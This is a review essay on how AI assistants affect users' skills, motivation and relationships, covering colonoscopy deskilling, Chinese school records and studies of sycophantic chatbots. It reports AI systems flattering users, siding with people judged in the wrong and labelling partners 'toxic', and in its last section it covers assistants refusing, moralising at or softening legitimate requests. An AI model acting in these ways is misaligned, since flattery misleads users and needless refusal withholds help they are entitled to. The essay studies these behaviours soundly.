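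Studies of learning often report that AI increases motivation. Students with AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial enjoyed studying more. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey, 65% reported that AI had made them more motivated to learn, while 13% reported a decline. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes several studies with similar results, including one in which Iranian learners of English were more motivated when their lessons used ChatGPT. However, *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which chatbots did not significantly raise motivation.

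These findings are compatible with Wu's, because enjoying work with an assistant is different from wanting to work without one. Someone who switches to an electric bike may enjoy cycling more and be less willing to ride an ordinary one. Enjoying assisted work might even make unaided work seem dull. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same students how motivated they were before they had the assistant, while they had it and after it was gone.

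Frequent users seem more cynical about their coursework. *Validating the AIM–N*, a study of university students, found that those who used AI more were more likely to feel that their academic tasks were pointless, and to work mainly because of deadlines and other pressure. They did not value learning significantly less. This is a correlation, and students who already think an assignment is busywork have an obvious reason to give it to an assistant.

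*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared people who wrote three goals for themselves with people who got goals written by a language model. Among the 332 who returned after two weeks, those who had written their own goals reported acting on an average of 1.95 of the three, compared with 1.43 for those with AI-written goals. They also remembered their goals better, although the AI-written ones contained more numbers, deadlines and concrete actions. Nobody in the study had lost access to an assistant, so annoyance or a shifted sense of how long tasks should take can't explain the difference. People probably cared less about goals they had not chosen themselves.

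## Do abilities decline over months or years of use?

Many of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, but a skill may take months to fade. A simple model of practice and forgetting, with invented numbers, roughly illustrates how long researchers might have to wait to see a decline.

Let s be a person's skill at some task, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as that person could ever be), and let q be the share of the work that they do without the assistant. Each week, skill changes by

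g × q × (1 − s) − f × s

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate g and slows down as the person approaches their limit. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate f. Skill stops changing when the two parts are equal, at

s = gq ÷ (gq + f)

With g = 0.2 and f = 0.02, the model gives these results:

| Share of work done unaided (q) | Where skill settles | Time to get halfway there |
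|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 3 weeks |
| 25% | 0.71 | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 0.33 | 23 weeks |

Someone who has always worked alone has a skill of 0.91. If they hand three quarters of the work to an assistant, they eventually lose about a fifth of their skill, but if they hand over 95%, they lose almost two thirds. Regular practice on even a quarter of the work therefore preserves most of the skill. The decline is slow. With 95% of the work handed over, skill is still 0.89 after one week and 0.84 after four, and it takes a year to fall to 0.45.

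A single session can't reveal a decline over months or years. People in Liu and colleagues' trials did worse after ten minutes of help, but that is too little time for skills to fade, so forgetting can't explain the result. They may have missed some useful practice or lost interest.

A beginner who does only 5% of the work unaided also ends up at 0.33, but rises to that level instead of falling to it. After a year, the beginner is at 0.26 and the former expert at 0.45. A researcher who tested them both much later would find the same low score, though the beginner never developed the skill (never-skilling) and the expert lost it (deskilling).

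The model leaves out a lot. For example, experts probably relearn a skill faster than beginners learn it. The model also includes no learning from assisted work, although the cover letter experiments showed that people can learn from it.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate model, which follows two broad abilities over adult life rather than one skill: fluid intelligence, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. In the model, each ability helps the other grow, and AI can strengthen or weaken these links. For example, AI might free people to do harder reasoning, or it might leave them so little reasoning to do that they pick up less knowledge.

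Jolakoski and colleagues assume that AI's influence follows an S-shaped curve, R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1), where R is AI capability divided by human ability. They use benchmark scores to put R at 0.54, which gives AI about 8% of its maximum influence. At R = 1 it would have 50%, so their model's forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

In the practice model, skill always settles at a stable level and recovers once practice resumes. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, that stable level disappears under some assumptions, and under others the two abilities rise and fall in cycles. But they chose the model's parameters to depict ageing plausibly, not to match data on AI users, and they call irreversible decline a hypothesis. There is also little reason yet to expect AI to affect intelligence as a whole. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) cites a recent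 discussion which warns that AI may impede particular skills but cautions against inferring a broad decline in basic ability.

### Doctors who look for growths in the colon

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI systems that mark suspected growths on the video. These systems do far less than a chatbot, but they take over a task that doctors used to practise all day.

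*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some dates but not others, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The share of these in which the doctor found at least one adenoma was 22.4% (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced.

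This is a drop of 6 percentage points, so doctors found adenomas in about 6 fewer patients out of every 100. Relative to the original rate of 28.4%, it is a drop of 21%. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "about 6%" to mean percentage points, which may make the drop sound less serious than it is. Allowing for sampling error, the true drop could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the drop, it is a case of deskilling. But the study did not compare their centres with others that went without AI over the same months.

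The flow of patients also changed in that time, because Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

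Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the biggest drop, about 12 points. Regression to the mean could explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but it is a less convincing explanation of why detection fell at all four, unless they all happened to have unusually high rates that autumn.

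The Polish doctors also found fewer adenomas than expected when they used AI. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, so one would expect a rate of around 36% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. The actual rate was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them were already doing worse than usual when they worked without it. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, and we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

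Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. For people who practise that much, the illustrative model predicts a loss of only about 7% over three months, far less than the 21% drop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. On this account, the doctors could still find adenomas but had got into the habit of searching less thoroughly. That would be different from the problem the airline pilots had, which was real trouble navigating without a computer.

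In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting hidden areas of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. This is reasonable in principle, but if it happened in Poland, the doctors should have improved at something else. They found no more advanced adenomas per patient than before, and the number of cancers they found hardly changed (six before, eight after). Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

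### What later colonoscopy studies found

Mori also took part in a longer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven of them were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

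| Doctors | Growths counted | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(In Poland, the last two columns cover the same months. In Norway, the last column covers the period after the doctors stopped using AI.)

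Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They also seemed to find more afterwards than before, but most of that gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

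This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. By a rough calculation, the margin of error allows for a drop of about 5 percentage points in either group. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came about a year and a half after their first on average. They might have improved more if they had never used AI, but the study had no comparison group of similar doctors to test this. It is therefore better evidence against deskilling than against never-skilling.

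The timing may also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost knowledge.

A larger study in Japan found no decline even while AI remained in use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors can improve for many other reasons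 over three years, which could have masked a loss.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets the same data less comfortingly. Doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is on, as with automation bias, and isn't a loss of skill. But the study was not randomised, and the rooms without AI may have had sicker patients, since an invasive cancer is usually harder to miss than a tiny polyp.

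By autumn 2026, reviewers had not settled the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new ways to detect the disease, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI in medicine doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The Polish study is weak evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill, but it is a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns centres to get AI now or later.

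### Two and a half years in Chinese schools

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, though it also has problems. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the research on homework that Contractor and Reyes cite, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China. A survey in June 2025 asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

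Nobody assigned students to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They measured how much a student's scores changed after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same period among students who never used it. This removes any constant difference between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a hard exam. The method works only if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. They moved almost exactly in parallel before the students started using it.

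After about six months of use, homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and the time spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. (The percentages are relative to the average score of students not using AI.)

The monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so the drop in scores means that AI users learned less of the new material than they would have without AI, not that they had forgotten a fifth of what they knew. Results from the high-school and college entrance exams support this interpretation. Those exams cover several years of work, and AI users as a whole scored only about 7% lower on them. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. Students who had started recently had learned most of the material before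 they used AI, and they seem to have kept it. If AI made students forget old lessons, recent starters should have lost more.

Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short experiments underestimate the long-run harm of AI. The pattern in their results supports this, but their estimates for the entrance exams are less reliable than those for the monthly exams. Each student took an entrance exam only once or twice, so the researchers couldn't check whether the two groups' scores had been following parallel trends beforehand.

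Most of the harm seems to be among students who had AI do their homework. About 81% of AI users finished their assignments much faster than the fastest students without AI, got good marks for them and then did badly in exams. Exam results suffered little among AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users. Both groups of AI users had done about equally well before, which makes it less likely that the slower group were just better students. But the students chose how to use AI, and those who choose to spend longer on homework may also be more willing to revise for exams.

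### Are the school results too large to believe?

The 20% loss is very large, equal to 1.4 standard deviations of students' average exam scores. Averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in a single subject, so the loss is about 0.7 standard deviations in the more usual single-subject units. The 17% loss in the Turkish experiment, which Strömberg and colleagues note is close to theirs, was only 0.19 standard deviations, less than a third as large. The Turkish students had used a chatbot for a single practice period, and months of missed practice could well do more harm.

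It is hard to attribute the whole drop in marks to boredom or illness. Students may turn to AI because they are losing interest in school, in which case their marks would have fallen anyway, but Strömberg and colleagues reply that hardly anyone's marks fall this much without AI. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so many could have lost interest without it, yet only five students who weren't using AI had their scores drop by more than 20% over a similar period.

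The evidence is weaker on starting dates, which students reported themselves, often long after they began using AI. A student whose marks began to fall in March might wrongly remember starting to use AI that month, which would make AI look like the cause even if it wasn't. Teachers told students to look up the registration date in their apps, but the researchers don't know how many did. School averages could provide a test that doesn't depend on memory. If the estimates are right, average scores should have fallen sharply in schools where AI use spread quickly, at least on exams of constant difficulty.

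The losses also seem to be getting smaller. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% in mid-2025, and they found a similar improvement among early users alone. Students or teachers may be learning to use AI better, although a 16% loss would still be serious.

### Brain recordings and a survey of users

Neither of two much-cited works from 2025 can show that AI causes decline, though both are often taken as evidence that it does. In one, as Jolakoski and colleagues summarise it, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions spread over four months. Some used a language model, some a search engine and some no tools. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp (EEG). People who used the language model were worse at quoting from the essays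 they had just written, and their recordings showed weaker connectivity, meaning activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated.

We would expect both results if the model had done much of the writing. People can't easily quote sentences they didn't compose, and someone with less work to do will probably show less of the brain activity that goes with it. Lower brain activity while using the model doesn't show that it has weakened anyone's abilities. To find out whether it had, the researchers would have to test people without it.

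They did something like this in a final session, in which people switched conditions. Only 18 of the 54 took part, and fewer still lost access to the language model, because some were switching to it. With groups this small, one or two unusual people can change the result. The volunteers who came back may also have differed from those who didn't. People who had written three essays unaided had already practised the task on which they were compared with former AI users, so a difference could reflect the AI users' missed practice instead of lost ability. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't establish lasting changes in the brain.

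The other work is Gerlich's survey of 666 people, mentioned earlier, in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The survey leaves the cause open, and it can't show a decline because it measured each person only once. Suppose that younger people use AI more and have had less practice at judging arguments. Heavy users would then score lower even if every one of them was improving each year. Testing the same 666 people again a year later would at least show whether the heavy users' scores had fallen, or had risen more slowly than other people's.

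### Repeated sessions over several weeks

Trattner describes two experiments that tested people repeatedly, which makes it possible to see change over time. In one, by Rani and colleagues (2026), people discussed the accuracy of claims with an AI system over four weeks. They judged claims better while they had its help. Their accuracy before they got help did not detectably improve from session to session, so they don't seem to have learned much from it. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell over the four weeks.

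That fall could be an early sign of deskilling, but participants may instead have grown tired of the study, or become less willing to make an effort right after getting the AI's help. A lasting loss of skill should also have lowered their accuracy at the start of each session, but Trattner reports a decline only on the test that followed AI use. Trattner also notes that no group did the same tasks for four weeks without AI, so we can't tell whether AI caused the fall.

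Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a task that required a series of decisions as the situation changed. People performed better while they had the help. Afterwards, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. This result counts against the idea that any use of AI leaves people worse off, although the study could have missed a loss.

Studies of this length could easily miss small losses. In the illustrative model, an expert who hands over 95% of their work loses about 7% of their skill in four weeks, and a study would need many participants to detect a loss that small. After six months, the loss would be about a third. Even a twelve-week chess study, described in a later section, covers about half of that time.

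## Do assistants make people less tolerant of disagreement?

People who get used to an assistant that never loses patience and usually takes their side may find friends, partners and political opponents harder to put up with. Developers train assistants partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. There is good evidence that assistants agree too much and that many people like it, but much less evidence that this changes how people treat each other.

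Assistants agree with users partly because of how they are trained. Companies collect people's judgements of which answers are better, train a preference model to predict those judgements, and then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that support them, the assistant learns to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that companies now use other training methods too, but that human feedback remains central. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming answer, and so will one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

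People don't enjoy every kind of flattery, however. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people who read and rated chatbot conversations liked chatbots that seemed excited to talk, disliked those that seemed eager to please, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it. OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models for being too sycophantic. Companies therefore have some reason to reduce flattery that users notice, but less reason to reduce agreement that users mistake for good judgement.

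### The argument for friction

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) accept that AI makes work easier and can relieve loneliness, but see a danger in both benefits. They argue that effort helps people learn, makes them feel competent and gives their achievements meaning. They favor a moderate amount of effort, because too much overwhelms people.

They make a similar argument about relationships. Loneliness, they say, is an unpleasant signal, like hunger, that prompts people to call an old friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline. An AI companion might relieve the loneliness without giving people friends. Friends and partners also disagree, disappoint and demand compromise, and their criticism helps people see when they are wrong.

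Most of this argument rests on psychology that did not involve AI, including research on loneliness, on desirable difficulties, and on how rewarding effort teaches people to persevere. The AI studies cited for it support narrower claims. The essay-writing experiment with brain recordings can't show a lasting decline. In another study, people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text written with ChatGPT. In a third, people felt more cared for after reading AI-written replies than human ones, though their ratings fell once they knew the source. A fourth found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, but it didn't test users. None of these studies shows that people with AI companions call their friends less often or handle arguments worse.

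The argument also depends on mental effort and social friction being much the same. Both are unpleasant and can be useful, but someone who stops struggling with essays won't necessarily become less patient with a difficult brother.

Zohar and colleagues distinguish AI from washing machines on the grounds that AI takes over intellectual and creative work, and that it removes useful effort along with the tedious kind. But they say it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships.

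### How often do assistants take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. One test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in professional advice columns. When these advisers took a clear position on what the person had done or planned to do, they endorsed the action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed users' actions "48% more". Their chart measures each model's distance from the human rate, so this seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

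That gap is huge, but it covers only answers that took a clear position, which made up less than a third of a typical model's answers. Models also endorsed users more than humans did when the researchers included the other answers. The human advisers were strangers and columnists, but an assistant might replace a close friend, who might well take someone's side more often than a stranger on Reddit does.

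Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

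The 51% figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts without discussing the case, and choosing at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. Distinguishing flattery from poor judgement would also require knowing how often the models blamed people the forum had cleared. On a third set of statements, about actions such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. These results are also becoming dated, since Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025.

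### Apologising after one conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

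Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got agreement and people who got criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, experiment 1 | Imagined conflict, experiment 2 | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
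| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, though still clear, for real conflicts, about which people presumably already had firm opinions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

Participants still preferred the agreeable replies, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. In the live chat, they rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted its ability 8% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply. Those readers trusted it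 more than readers who were told the same reply came from an AI, but it didn't influence them more.

The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral group. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore show that flattering and critical chatbots have different effects, but not whether the flattering one made people less willing to apologise or the critical one made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

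*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. Blame is different from willingness to apologise, but this suggests that the critic may account for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. If so, an assistant that disagrees with users could help them make peace.

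More apologies would not always be better, because some participants may have owed none. No independent person judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chat. All the ratings also came right after a single conversation. People often intend to apologise and never do, or refuse at first and apologise later, and the researchers did not follow up to see what participants did.

### Exposure to opposing views

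*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on how chatbots affect political opinions. In the first, described in Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control. Some used a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, some used one that questioned those views, and some used one with no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and health care.

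After short conversations with the affirming chatbots, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. The questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. So an assistant can also expose people to opposing views when they are willing to listen. Longer-lasting effects also seem possible, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

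It is hard to get people to choose such a conversation. Participants preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the questioning ones were highly biased. Holding less extreme views also doesn't necessarily make people more tolerant of disagreement. Someone can become less sure about gun control and still refuse to discuss it with a relative who disagrees.

The third experiment tested validation and one-sided facts separately. One-sided facts contributed more to making opinions extreme, while validation contributed more to making the conversation enjoyable. An assistant that stopped complimenting its users but still selected facts to suit them would therefore solve only the less important problem. Assistants may select facts this way without being told to take sides. Researchers at Penn State found that language models mirrored users' political views more when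 the models could infer those views from the conversation.

### Do other people seem harder by comparison?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the comparison with other people more directly. They first asked 228 people what support they wanted from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) from those close to them than from AI, but similar amounts of practical advice from both. This complicates Zohar and colleagues' view of friends as useful critics, because people seem to go to friends largely for understanding. It also means an agreeable assistant competes with friends to provide what people most want from them.

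In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small and concern an imagined conversation.

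The main study lasted three weeks and began with 1,400 people. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares people who had the agreeable chatbot with those who had the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
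|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the chatbot | −0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |

This is the best evidence that agreeable AI can make other people seem less satisfying, though the effect is small. Average satisfaction with other people was 5.51 out of 7 among those who used the agreeable chatbot and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was wider for the neutral chatbot, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the idea that other people seem less satisfying when compared with an agreeable chatbot. But the researchers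 could not randomly assign how well understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself.

The results for behaviour are more reassuring. Over three weeks, people did not spend less time with others or become less humble about their own opinions. The first result is evidence against Zohar and colleagues' fear that agreeable AI suppresses the loneliness that prompts people to seek company. But three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to end a friendship, and time spent together is a poor measure of how people handle a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

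Letting people choose their chatbot may not help much. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful.

### Handing over judgement in real conversations

People's behaviour is harder to observe outside experiments. Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to delegate actions that should express their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems,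 compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In one recurring pattern, users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. The assistant called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told the user to leave, without asking what the user valued in the relationship. Users often asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them. This resembles Guingrich and colleagues' example of belief offloading, in which an assistant judges a partner after hearing only one side. In another pattern, the assistant wrote romantic or family messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Some later regretted it and said the message didn't sound like them.

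The classification can't show how often the advice was bad. Some partners are abusive, and a friend who heard the same story might also say "leave". Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not always harmful. They found clear signs that users had taken actions at odds with their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, though this is probably an underestimate because few people return to a chatbot to report regret.

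More worryingly, Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations users chose to rate, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. But if companies train assistants on these ratings, they may reward the behaviour that leads users to hand over their judgement.

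### Companionship and problematic use

Some people use an assistant more as a companion than as an adviser. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) summarise mixed findings on this use. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduces loneliness, especially when people feel heard. Yuan and colleagues found that lonely people often turned to companions and that continued use could leave them more cut off from others. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* argues that people who get unconditional validation from machines may struggle to tolerate real relationships. It also reports that heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but calls such findings preliminary. Lonely people have more reason to use a companion, so the correlation alone can't show that companions make people lonely.

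Suh and colleagues' own study has the advantage of following up a randomised experiment after a long interval. In summer 2024, Suh and another group of researchers asked 89 people to talk to an assistant about personal and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used AI as they normally did. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the assistant but not more dependent on it. A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 participants. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social connectedness, dependence or problematic use (use that people find hard to control and that interferes with other parts of their lives).

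So five weeks of emotional conversations with an assistant do not necessarily cause lasting harm, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People who had talked to an assistant every day were somewhat lonelier a year later, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. People who dropped out were more likely than those who stayed to have a mental health condition at the start (74% against 47%), so the survey probably missed some of those most at risk.

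People's reasons for using AI mattered more than which group they had been in. Those who wanted company or escape from AI use in 2024 scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Emotional use was more closely associated with problematic use than frequent use was. But the measures of emotional and problematic use overlap, because the first asked whether people used AI to manage their feelings and the second partly measures whether they turn to it to relieve anxiety. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven of the 114 people scoring above the middle of the scale. Even a rise in problematic use would not establish a loss of tolerance for disagreement, because someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot may still get on well with other people.

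Whether a companion does harm also depends on what it replaces. A teenager might use it instead of spending an awkward afternoon with classmates, while the widow in Zohar and colleagues' example might otherwise be alone.

An assistant could even help someone rehearse a disagreement by playing, say, a landlord who refuses to return a deposit or a partner who feels neglected. Unlike having the assistant write the message, rehearsing makes the user find the words and leaves them to have the real conversation. The experiments described here did not test such rehearsals, and the assistant would have to play someone less agreeable than it usually is.

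## How often do assistants refuse or soften hard material?

Besides removing disagreement through flattery, an assistant can keep disturbing material out of a conversation. Developers give assistants protective defaults, which are built-in behaviours, such as refusing, warning or softening, meant to shield users or others from harm. A pupil who asks about a massacre might get no answer, or one that leaves out the killing. Assistants now seem to rarely refuse legitimate questions about history, politics or literature. Softening looks more common, but researchers have mostly measured it in small or old models.

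### What holding back looks like

Suppose a student asks how soldiers killed the inhabitants of a village. The table gives invented examples of how an assistant might hold back.

| Behaviour | What the student gets | Can the student tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing for safety | "I can't describe graphic violence." | Yes |
| Declining for lack of knowledge | "I have no reliable information about this village." | Yes |
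| Warning | A full account, after a note that it is distressing | Yes |
| Redirecting | An offer to explain the causes of the war instead | Usually |
| Moralising | A remark that it is wrong to dwell on such details | Yes |
| Softening | "Many villagers lost their lives in the fighting." | Only by knowing the history already |

Declining for lack of knowledge isn't protective, and it is often right. The other behaviours can occur together in one reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which did not comply in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave a moral reason, such as the harm the act would do, and only 6% cited the developer's rules. More than half offered other help, and 39% provided some. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 4%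 or less.

Refusing was usually correct here, because the requests were harmful. The results therefore can't show how often assistants moralise at people who ask legitimate questions.

### Measuring needless refusals

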